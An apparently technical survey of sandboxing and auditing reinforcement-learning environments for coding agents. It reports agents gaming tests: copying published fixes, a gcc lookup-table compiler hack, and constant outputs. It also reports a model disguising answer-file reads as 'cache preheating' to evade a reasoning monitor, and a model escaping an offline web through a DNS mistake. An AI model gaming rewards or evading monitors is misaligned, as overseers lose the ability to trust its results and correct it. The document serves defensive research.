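The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* calls a full network cut unreasonable because agents need a connection for setup, documentation and packages. For an old bug, much of this can be supplied in advance. But the report's experiments suggest a stronger argument for network access, that models come to depend on the conditions they train in. Models trained on recorded work from one agent program did not transfer strongly to other programs. With the amount of data held fixed, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose as the training examples covered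 more formats for calling tools. If the format of a tool call matters this much, a model trained without a working network may use one badly later. This is an inference, since neither experiment varied network access.

Adams and colleagues at Poolside regard searching the web for context as a vital ability, and think blocking it would make a test too unlike the way people use the agent. They describe a Terminal-Bench task about path tracing, a method of rendering images. The agent searched for similar problems, found a small path tracer called smallpt on its author's website, and drew on it without copying it directly. Good engineers often start from a solved problem related to their own, and a rule about web addresses can't distinguish that from cheating.

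Adams and colleagues therefore want to judge how an agent reached its answer as well as whether the tests pass. This keeps the tools available, but it relies on a judge that can detect cheating. They acknowledge that their judges catch only known forms of cheating, and training rewards a policy for finding others.

Some tasks also can't run offline. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must download a YouTube video of the text game Zork and extract the moves. In one recorded run, an agent using GPT-5.4 also searched a speedrunning site for the solution. Allowing network access only to the video's address would have kept the task possible and blocked that search.

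### The case for cutting the network

In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of rewarding partly correct patches. For every method, they disabled the network and replaced each repository's history with a single commit during both training and evaluation. Such a comparison needs strict isolation because a method might otherwise score best by encouraging agents to find the published fix.

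Agents trained in sealed sandboxes still improved substantially. With the new reward method, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 26.0% to 38.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model rose from 47.4% to 65.0% on their version of the same benchmark. Both teams also tested in sealed sandboxes, so the gains don't show how well the agents would use an open network.

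The isolation in *MiMo-V2.6* is less strict, because the agent keeps the commit history up to the base commit and the third-party packages it needs to rebuild the project. Cutting off network access also makes grading more repeatable, because a test that contacts a live website can change its result even when the code hasn't changed. *MiMo-V2.6* requires a task's tests to give the same results in eight repeated runs.

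For many repair tasks, an agent may lose little by working offline. In the earlier experiment by Ludwig and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash scored almost the same with no network as with an open network and an instruction to write its own fix. The prompts also differed between the two conditions, but the result doesn't suggest that legitimate browsing helped much on those tasks.

### Deciding task by task

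Zarov and colleagues disabled the network where they could and wrote specific permissions for tasks that needed more access, because an open network exposes the fix to the agent and a blocked one limits what the agent can do. A machine-learning task may need a pretrained model, for example, while a parser bug needs nothing from outside. The drawback is that somebody has to write and test the permissions for every kind of task.

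Cursor prefers tasks that avoid the conflict. If a repository has never been public, the agent can't find the fix on the web, so developers can leave ordinary tools available. Jain adds that some evaluations are meant to measure how well an agent uses the context around a codebase. In those evaluations, broad access is part of the task, and removing it would change what the score measures.

These positions mostly concern different work, so they conflict less than they seem to. The strict setups are used for repairing bugs that have published fixes, while Poolside's best examples come from open-ended tasks. A developer can reasonably isolate the first kind of task and keep search in the second. But training only on isolated repairs may not teach the agent to do research.

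### The costs that teams have measured

The clearest measured loss from isolation is nine SWE-bench Verified tasks that Liu and colleagues can't grade offline. Agents had solved each of them in runs with network access, but the tests timed out in every offline rollout. Four come from the Python HTTP library requests, four from Sphinx and one from the plotting library Matplotlib. Their tests send files and login details to a public testing site, post to a text-sharing service, or check live links. The team kept one other task that timed out both online and offline, because the network cut had not caused the timeouts.

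Nine tasks are a small part of the benchmark, but leaving such tasks out of a training set disproportionately removes practice with code that communicates over a network, which is an ordinary part of software work.

Hardening can also block legitimate work. Zarov and colleagues fixed problems in 23 environments where the checks blocked legitimate builds, or where the grader or an output limit hid results. The number with blocked builds may be much smaller. A blocked build matters more in training than in ordinary use, because a reward of zero for legitimate work teaches the policy to avoid whatever set off the check. The team now measures false alarms in real rollouts and treats runtime warnings as informational.

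Other restrictions deliberately forbid ordinary programming practices. In tasks that ask for a complete program in Rust, the build rejects `unsafe` code, which turns off some of the language's memory checks. It also rejects dependencies that run code during the build, as many common Rust packages do. These rules stop an agent from passing off another program as its own, but they also reject legitimate programs that use either feature. They suit a task about writing everything from scratch but would be far too strict for repairing an existing Rust project.

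Sometimes it is better to change the task than to remove a tool. In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler, and the sandbox had to contain the existing compiler gcc because the build needed it. One agent ran gcc on the public test programs, stored the results in a table and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt. Zarov and colleagues found that when they rewrote the test programs more thoroughly, the table had no match for 98.6% of them. They recommend generating new programs for each build.

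Stronger containment also takes engineering time. OpenAI has written that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, quoted in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, discussed the stricter step of disconnecting whole data centres. He thought that research groups would then have to work inside them, and doubted that the security benefit would justify the burden if only one company did it. A sandbox for one old Python repository needs far less work than securing a large laboratory whose researchers constantly change their environments.

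The most important cost remains unknown, because none of these reports compares how agents trained in sealed and open sandboxes later perform on real work. UNN, citing TechCrunch, similarly reports that it is still unclear how effective OpenAI's new method is compared with training on the open internet.

A fair experiment would train two copies of one model on the same private tasks, giving only one copy network access. Both would then attempt new private tasks with every tool available. The tasks have to be private because the copy with network access could otherwise learn to retrieve published fixes, and the experiment would measure the effect of copying rather than of practice with tools.

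### Mirrors frozen at the task's date

A *date-frozen mirror* is a package server that applies the date limit described earlier to every package it offers. An ordinary install request then returns the version that a developer would have received on the day of the base commit. This also prevents failures caused by current packages that no longer work with old code. One server can handle many tasks if it stores each file's publication date and applies a separate limit for each sandbox.

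The freeze isn't perfectly realistic. Maintainers sometimes delete old releases. They may also add a file for a newer version of Python to a release that is years old, and a strict date limit would hide that file even if the agent's Python needs it. The developer should therefore rebuild the project through the mirror before training and approve individual exceptions to the date limit.

A date limit doesn't protect a task made by deleting a feature or inserting a bug, because the project's earlier releases contain the correct code. Adams and colleagues recorded a case in which an agent working on the astronomy library Astropy tried to download a different release to read the original version of a function. For artificial tasks, the mirror should block every release of the project, whatever its date.

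### OpenAI's offline web

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a substitute for web search. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of indexed and cached web pages, which agents use without touching live sites. The agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer. OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says models can still learn to browse, search and use applications in the offline world.

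This is the best answer to Poolside's worry about losing search as a skill, since an agent can practise forming a query, choosing among results and reading a page. But it doesn't replace containment, because the model that reached the internet in September escaped from this offline world through a mistake in the name-lookup settings.

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a customer product in which ChatGPT can open a particular address only if the page is in the index or cache. It advises against offline search for work that needs current information or guaranteed access to a page. The training system may differ, but any collection of saved pages has gaps. An agent trained on saved pages may also get little practice with slow sites, changing pages and refused requests.

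For bug repair, a saved copy of the web protects outside sites but can still leak the answer, because it may include the merged pull request that fixed the bug. The builder can either use pages collected before the base commit, for example from Common Crawl, a public archive of dated web crawls, or use a newer collection that leaves out the project's code, issue tracker and release notes. The older pages are safer, because a blog post or forum answer on an unrelated site in the newer collection may quote the fix. The newer collection also has newer tutorials, but an old project seldom needs them.

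### Private and synthetic tasks

Private tasks have no solutions on the web, so agents can keep web access while working on them. *MiMo-V2.6* collects development requests from the company's own employees, including new features, debugging and routine maintenance. These requests resemble daily work more closely than old bug reports do. But many lack the tests that would come with a merged fix, so agents have to write them, and a weak test can reward a wrong solution. The supply of these requests is also small compared with what public code provides.

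An open network creates a different risk when the code is private, because the agent could send the code elsewhere. The sandbox should still restrict uploads and exclude credentials, even if the agent may read any public page.

Synthetic tasks are much easier to produce in quantity. The Qwen team made about 800,000 in more than nine programming languages by inserting bugs into existing projects. It kept a bug only if the bug made existing tests fail and removing it made them pass again. If the project is public, the correct code is too, so these tasks need as much isolation as tasks based on real bugs. The inserted bugs also may not resemble the mistakes people make.

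Once somebody publishes an original task, an agent with network access may be able to find its solution online. Adams and colleagues saw agents search the web for solutions to Terminal-Bench tasks, even though those tasks do not come directly from merged fixes. Jain describes an agent that found a copy of SWE-bench online, with the hidden tests and the reference fix. A team that wants to leave the network open should keep its tasks and solutions private for as long as it uses them.

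### Whether a sealed sandbox looks like a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in real use. Jain reports that stronger models can sometimes detect an evaluation, especially when the task comes from an old public repository. In the jq case, the clue was a program that already contained the fix. Opening the network would not have hidden that program or a task's origin in an old public repository.

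A blocked network is only weak evidence to an agent that it is being tested, because some products block network access too. *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment* (Willison, 2026) describes experiments with the sandbox in which ChatGPT runs code for its users. Ordinary programs could not reach the internet, but pip and npm could install packages through internal servers, and a special tool could download selected public files. An agent in a sealed training sandbox with a package mirror would find similar limits.

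A repository with one commit, no remote and code from years ago looks more artificial than an ordinary one. Keeping the history up to the base commit removes one of these signs without weakening isolation. Using packages from the date of that commit removes another. Telling the agent which connections are available keeps it from wasting turns and reveals little, since it would learn this from its first failed request.

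The larger danger is that the agent might learn to write its own fix only when it can't look one up. If every public bug comes with a closed network and every private task with an open one, the agent can tell which kind of task it has by checking its network access. Closing the network for some private tasks would make that clue less reliable. A team can also test the finished agent on private tasks with the network open and look for attempts to find a ready-made answer.

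How much this matters is uncertain. Jain calls changes in behaviour during evaluation a harder open problem and warns that sealing the history and network won't solve it. The Cursor comparison measured how scores changed under isolation, but not whether agents noticed the isolation and acted differently because of it.

### A task that needs a download during its tests

Suppose the maintainers of `quotecsv`, the invented Go library, receive a request to read files in a compression format that the library doesn't support. The reference fix adds a compression module, and the hidden tests can't compile without it. The base commit dates from 12 March, the fix uses a version of the module from 2 April, and the maintainers merged the fix on 20 April.

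| Option | What the agent can do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No network, nothing added | Write code, but not compile it with a new module | The reference fix fails, so the task is ungradeable |
| The fix's module in the image | Compile and test with that module | Its presence is a hint; solutions with other modules fail |
| A package proxy for grading only | Name any module, but not try it first | A small mistake in an unfamiliar library can fail an otherwise good fix |
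| A frozen mirror in both phases | Choose a module, install it and test the result | The mirror needs upkeep and becomes part of the boundary |

Liu and colleagues use a proxy for grading only on SWE-bench Pro, where they retain all 731 tasks. That is a reasonable choice for a benchmark in which most fixes need no new package. For this training task, the frozen mirror is better because choosing and trying a module is a large part of the work. The developer can set it up as follows:

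1. Run the reference fix in a fresh grading sandbox and log the requests its tests make. Here they fetch only the compression module and its dependencies.
2. Set the mirror's date limit to 12 March. Try the fix with the newest module version from before that date, and permit the April version only if the older one doesn't work.
3. Refuse `quotecsv` itself, under both of its names, and its forks in both phases.
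4. Confirm that the reference fix passes and the unchanged code fails. Then try a correct solution that uses a different module, which should also pass.
5. Request a later release of `quotecsv` from inside the sandbox and confirm that the mirror refuses it.

If the team has no mirror, it can put the module the fix needs and a few common alternatives in the image and list them in the prompt. If the tests download a fixed sample file, the developer can save it in the grading image. If they contact a live service, the developer can replace it with a local imitation. *MiMo-V2.6* does this for its office-work tasks, using imitations that reproduce each service's operations, output formats and error messages.

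Dropping the task is also reasonable when it isn't worth the time needed to repair it. Liu and colleagues discarded about 64% of their 21,099 candidate training tasks for other reasons, so losing one more from a large training set matters little. Benchmark maintainers should publish the list of tasks they drop, because two scores are comparable only if they cover the same tasks.

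## Testing the sandbox before and during training

A control can fail while training appears to run normally. The jail that never worked and the 240 training steps without a prune both went unnoticed because sandboxes kept starting and rewards kept arriving. Developers therefore need tests that reject a faulty environment before training, and audits that find what those tests missed.

### Accepting one environment

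An acceptance test should run on the finished image, with the same account and network policy as training. It should reject the task if any check fails or can't run. In the script below, `extra_objects` stands for the comparison of stored Git objects, `find_fix` for the content search, `probe` for a connection attempt from inside the sandbox, and `grade` for the grader used in training.

```
set -euo pipefail
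fail() { echo "REJECT $TASK: $1" >&2; exit 1; }

# 1. No history beyond the base commit
out=$(extra_objects "$BASE") || fail "history check did not run"
[ -z "$out" ] || fail "objects from after the base commit"

# 2. No copy of the fix elsewhere in the image
out=$(find_fix fix.patch) || fail "content search did not run"
[ -z "$out" ] || fail "copy of the fix in $out"

# 3. The permitted address answers and the others don't
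probe "$ALLOWED" || fail "the probe does not work"
for address in $FORBIDDEN; do
  if probe "$address"; then fail "reached $address"; fi
done

# 4. The grader accepts the fix and rejects no change
[ "$(grade fix.patch)" = 1 ]   || fail "reference fix rejected"
[ "$(grade empty.patch)" = 0 ] || fail "empty patch accepted"
```

The first probe goes to an address the sandbox should be able to reach. Otherwise, if the sandbox lacks the probing tool, every probe will fail and the sandbox will appear isolated. If the sandbox has no network, the developer can start a small server inside it for this probe. The other probes should try targets that must be blocked, including the cloud metadata addresses, the project's code host, an ordinary website and, if there is a package proxy, a later release of the project.

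The script needs a test too. The developer can run it on three deliberately flawed copies of the image and confirm that it rejects each one for the right reason. The first contains a later commit, the second contains a stray copy of the corrected file, and the third has an open network.

The gradings at the end catch many broken tasks. Of the 21,099 candidates that Liu and colleagues examined, the reference fix failed its own task's tests in 1,652. But passing both gradings shows only that the tests distinguish the reference fix from no change. For the 17,861 tasks that passed, the team had a model write plausible but wrong patches, as well as correct patches that differed from the reference fix, and scored them with the training grader. The tests were too loose in 30.0% of these tasks and too strict in 17.6%. The 30.0% figure is a minimum, because the model may have missed a wrong patch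 that would have passed.

The full script is too slow to run before every rollout, but the checks for leftover refs and forbidden addresses are quick enough. If one fails, the platform should discard the rollout before the agent's first command. The agent can't exploit this rule, because it hasn't run anything yet. *One to More, More to One* applies the same rule to its history clean-up, invalidating the whole episode if the clean-up fails.

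### Sending an agent to find leaks

An acceptance script finds only the leaks its author thought of. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi therefore had a dedicated agent attack its prepared environments before training. The developers gave the agent examples of cheating from their early experiments, such as recovering a solution from a cache or from a preinstalled copy of the project. The agent checked each environment for these known routes and also looked for new ones.

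The agent found many routes that the developers had not seen in training and that their clean-up didn't cover. The developers improved the clean-up and the access restrictions, then ran the agent again on the corrected environments. It kept finding more weaknesses in later rounds. The developers stopped when the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

That is a sensible stopping rule, but it depends on the ability and persistence of one agent. Training involves far more attempts than any test. Each step of the MiMo run used about 25,000 rollouts, so a route that an agent finds once in 10,000 attempts would turn up two or three times per step. The policy also improves during training, so it may learn to exploit flaws that the testing agent could not.

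In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured what testing before training can miss. They built 256 small repositories with weaknesses such as editable tests and readable answer files. A repair process that ran only before training fixed nine of them. Copying those repairs to repositories with the same structure raised the number to 192. The other 64 had weaknesses from two families that the process had missed entirely. Repairs made during training covered all 256.

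A developer can make the testing agent better at finding leaks by telling it what to look for, including the fix's commit hash and a distinctive line of code from the fix. An agent in training has to recognise the fix without this information, so the testing agent should find leaks sooner.

### Auditing rollouts during training

Zarov and colleagues found that many kinds of fault came to light in rollouts and not in code review. They audited the Avalon-M1 run every one to three days. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments, and reduced every session to a record of its tool results, rewards, errors and reason for ending. They then ran four kinds of check:

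- **Run-wide invariants.** Some things should never happen in any environment. A session shouldn't have two final results, receive a result after it has ended, or earn a reward that isn't a finite number.
- **Health rates.** The team counted sessions lost to faults in the environment or the platform.
- **Signatures.** A search of commands and outputs looked for attempts to read the grader's files, Git commands that reach past the base commit, downloads from code hosts, and feedback that resembles the reference answer.
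- **Scores.** The team looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, and inspected the three best sessions in each environment.

If many sessions get exactly the same score, it usually means that a constant answer earns credit. In an environment where agents wrote a WebAssembly interpreter, 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74. A program could get that score, which was 75% of the best honest result, by printing "error" for every input. The team changed such scoring rules and added tests to confirm that trivial programs score about zero. For a repair task, the equivalent test checks that an empty patch is rejected.

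For the best sessions, the team rebuilt the submitted program from the record of the agent's edits and checked what it did. They confirmed every finding in the original logs before acting on it. During the run, they merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Many of these fixes were unrelated to cheating. For example, faults that ended sessions early affected 49 environments, and wrong grades or broken tasks affected 34.

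The score checks must be adapted for bug repair, where every rollout scores either 0 or 1. Near-identical patches from many rollouts are a better sign of cheating, especially if they share names or comments with the reference fix. A match on a one-line fix is weak evidence, because there may be only one natural way to write it. A reviewer can read successes on tasks that the policy had never solved before, instead of the top three sessions. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, early cheating grew 2.4 times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones.

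Comparing pass rates can show which behaviour to investigate first. *The Verification Horizon* reports that agents in the Qwen team's hardened environment searched the repository's history in 21.1% of rollouts. Those rollouts passed slightly less often than average (56.6% against 60.0%), so the searches probably helped little. Agents retrieved some form of the existing solution in only 4.3% of rollouts, but 72.3% of these passed, so training is much more likely to be rewarding retrieval than searching.

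A sudden gain on one benchmark, such as Poolside's 20% jump over a weekend, is another warning sign. So is a widening gap between the ordinary pass rate and the pass rate without flagged rollouts. In the Qwen team's unmonitored run, the ordinary rate could stay high while the rate without flagged rollouts fell sharply late in training. Audits should continue even if an early one is clean, because cheating can increase later. In Lu's experiment with no defence, the policy hardly cheated for the first 50 steps, but by step 72 it was cheating in more than 20% of rollouts.

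### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen rollouts and finds no use of a leak. If the true rate of leak use is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the reviewer finds no cases in a sample of 300 rollouts, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, a sample of *n* rollouts with no cases gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*. If the reviewer finds one case in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

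This calculation holds only if the reviewer misses nothing. A reviewer who recognises only 60% of cases can rule out only rates above about 1.7%, and needs 500 clean rollouts to rule out rates above 1%. The sample must also be random across the whole period and all tasks. Eight rollouts of one task share the same image, and therefore the same leaks, so they provide less evidence than eight rollouts of different tasks.

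Reading a random sample of rollouts works well for finding common leaks but badly for finding leaks confined to a few tasks. If 5% of rollouts use a leak, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if one task in 1,000 exposes its fix and every rollout on that task copies it, a random sample of 300 would miss the problem about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Signature searches cover every rollout, so they are better at finding rare leaks of a known kind, while random reading can reveal kinds that nobody has written a signature for.

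The result also applies only to the policy that produced the rollouts. The rate could be below 1% on Monday and much higher by Friday if training reinforces use of the leak.

### Responding to a detected hack

Once an audit confirms that a rollout copied the fix, the developer can repair the environment, drop the rollout, set its reward to zero or give it a negative reward. The table gives the resulting advantages for an example group of eight rollouts, in which two copied the fix, one repaired the bug and five failed. The last row uses a negative reward of −1.

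| Response | Each copied fix | The real fix | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Drop the two copies | No update | +0.833 | −0.167 |
| Set their reward to 0 | −0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| Set their reward to −1 | −0.875 | +1.125 | +0.125 |

Dropping copied solutions from training avoids reinforcing them but doesn't discourage them. Giving them a reward of zero treats them like any other failure. A reward of −1 discourages them strongly, but it also lowers the group average so much that the other failed attempts get a positive advantage and become slightly more likely.

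The differences grow when the detector misses some copies. Suppose every copy passes the tests and the detector catches 90% of them. If the developer drops the caught copies, the remaining ones have an average reward of 1. If caught copies get a reward of 0, the average for copying is 0.1, which is better than honest work on a task that the policy solves less than 10% of the time. If they get −1, the average is −0.8, which is worse than honest work on every task.

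The detector can also flag a real fix by mistake. If that fix is the only success in its group, dropping it or scoring it zero leaves the group with no update, while a reward of −1 gives the correct fix an advantage of −0.875.

Repairing the environment doesn't change these numbers for rollouts already collected, but it stops the same copy from passing when the task comes up again. Lu and colleagues compared this approach with the others by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on their 256 repositories for 160 steps, then testing it on 120 other tasks that still had their weaknesses. They use "penalty" to mean setting the reward to zero.

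| Response during training | Cheating in training | Cheating in the test | Tasks solved honestly within eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Drop every flagged task | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Drop flagged rollouts | 0.2% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Zero reward for flagged rollouts | 0.1% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Repair the environment | 0.1% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

The last four rows used the same detector, which examined what the submitted code did. Dropping rollouts and zeroing them worked about equally well. Dropping whole tasks failed because false alarms added up across each task's 16 rollouts, and by step 55 only five of the 256 tasks were left.

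Repairing leaks worked best, but each approach had a single training run, so some of its lead could be chance. The model also edited each repository in one turn and had no Git history to search. The result supports repairing leaks promptly, but it doesn't measure the benefit for a full coding agent.

During the repair process, a second model proposed each repair, and the system accepted it only if the task description and scored tests were intact, the recorded cheat now failed, and a known good solution still passed. The system rejected all 448 repairs attempted in response to false alarms. For a leaky repository, the equivalent is to rebuild the image, confirm that the recorded commands no longer reach the fix, and rerun the acceptance script. Every other task from the same build script needs the same treatment. In one run, 11 direct repairs secured all 256 repositories because the system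 copied them to similar ones.

Lu and colleagues leave the reward of the cheating rollout unchanged so the policy has no immediate reason to hide what it did. This is reasonable when repairs take only a step or two, but if a repair takes days, a confirmed copy shouldn't keep its reward in the meantime.

MiMo's developers use repair alongside their zero reward for confirmed copies. A grading agent looks for copying by examining all the rollouts in a group together, with their patches and test results. If its reply is unusable, training uses the original advantages, so a copy in that group is still rewarded. Counting the unusable replies would show how often the correction fails to run.

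For most teams, the best combination is to repair the environment, give confirmed copies zero reward, and drop doubtful rollouts. A negative reward requires a detector with very few false alarms.

### Instructions, hooks and imperfect monitors

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest control to add. Adams and colleagues at Poolside told their hack-prone model not to use online solutions or task-specific hints, and not to copy from other branches, tags or logs in the Git project. They report that this partly reduced cheating, but give no figures. They also argue that once the prompt defines cheating, the developer can fairly penalise an agent for it.

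A *hook* is a small program that inspects each tool call before it runs. *IQuest-Q1* uses hooks in three coding-agent programs to block attempts to retrieve an existing solution. The agent gets an explicit message and can continue the task. The developers write the rules from cheating they have already observed, so hooks, like other command filters, can miss new kinds of cheating. The report includes no measurement of the hooks' effect. *IQuest-Q1* also excludes rollouts with confirmed cheating from training and flags suspicious ones for further review.

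A monitor checks the record of a rollout for cheating by the agent. The Qwen team's monitor compared each rollout with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request, and penalised the tokens involved. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent read a sample of rollouts, mostly ones that had passed or had set off the monitor, and the team added any recurring new pattern to the list.

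On three SWE-bench variants, the share of rollouts that passed with flagged behaviour fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a team tracking only the total would have thought the monitor made the model worse. However, the same kind of monitor was used both to train the model and to measure the improvement, so the flagged share would also have fallen if the model had learned to evade the monitor.

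Lu and colleagues saw such evasion when their monitor read the model's reasoning and comments. The model began describing its reading of the answer file as "cache preheating", and the monitor's detection rate fell below 1% after step 67. By the end, the model cheated slightly more than one trained with no defence. A version of the monitor given only the code stopped the cheating but wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions. For repository tasks, the recorded commands and the data they returned are better evidence than the agent's account of its work.

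When cheating is rare, a monitor's false alarms can outnumber the real cases it catches. Suppose 1% of rollouts cheat, and a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 rollouts, it flags 90 that cheated and 495 that didn't, so about 15% of its flags are right. Somebody should therefore confirm a finding in the logs before changing a reward.

A monitor detects cheating more accurately when it compares several rollouts. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested models on 517 artificial but realistic coding rollouts. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one rollout at a time and 63% when given several together, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Newer models would probably do better. Detection also improved when more of the rollouts in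 a batch were honest, which suggests that cheating becomes harder to recognise as it becomes more common.

Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity instead of its text. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) trained such a monitor on 173,561 annotated records from Qwen3-8B, including failed cheating attempts. Combined with features of the final files, the monitor ranked a cheating rollout above an honest one on the same problem about 99.7% of the time, and added only 8 milliseconds. It might become less accurate if its output were part of the reward, because training would then favour cheating it misses.

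### When a policy needs retraining

Closing a leak does not remove the cheating a policy has already learned from it. Lu and colleagues took a policy that cheated in 88.3% of its training rollouts and continued training it with repairs switched on. Measured cheating in training fell to zero within two steps, largely because they count only cheats that pass and the repaired graders rejected them. After 80 more steps, the policy still cheated in 85.7% of test rollouts on tasks that still had their weaknesses. The model had not cheated on those tasks before reinforcement learning began.

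A likely explanation is that when nearly every rollout tries the old cheat and fails, all the rewards in a group are zero, so there is no update. Training can't discourage the cheat until some rollouts in the group succeed without it.

Repairs worked far better when they came earlier. In another run, each repair took effect 50 steps late, but still before step 72, when cheating rose sharply in the undefended run. The finished policy cheated in 0.2% of test rollouts. It solved fewer tasks than the policy trained with repairs made without delay (39.2% against 46.7%), but the difference may be due to chance, since there was only one run of each.

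These results come from one small model, so they don't establish a safe number of copied fixes. They do suggest basing the decision on how much reward the leak has already earned:

1. Find out when the leak appeared, from the build records and the images that each rollout used.
2. Search every rollout since then for successful use of it, and plot the rate over time.
3. If no copied fix earned a reward, repair the environment and continue from the current checkpoint, the latest saved copy of the model.
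4. If the rate of rewarded copying has risen, return to the last checkpoint from before the rise and resume with the repaired environment.
5. If the leak was there from the start and no clean checkpoint exists, restart from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

A few cases of copying among tens of thousands of rollouts, with no upward trend, probably don't justify discarding a long run. To help settle doubtful cases, the developer can place a decoy in sandboxes reserved for testing, such as a later commit labelled as a fix for the bug but containing a harmless wrong change. If the current policy opens or copies the decoy much more often than the model did before reinforcement learning, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint.

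Frequent checkpoints greatly reduce the training lost in a rollback. Liu and colleagues evaluate a checkpoint every 20 updates, so returning to the last clean one discards at most 20 updates of sound training. The developer should also remove the affected rollouts from any fine-tuning dataset.
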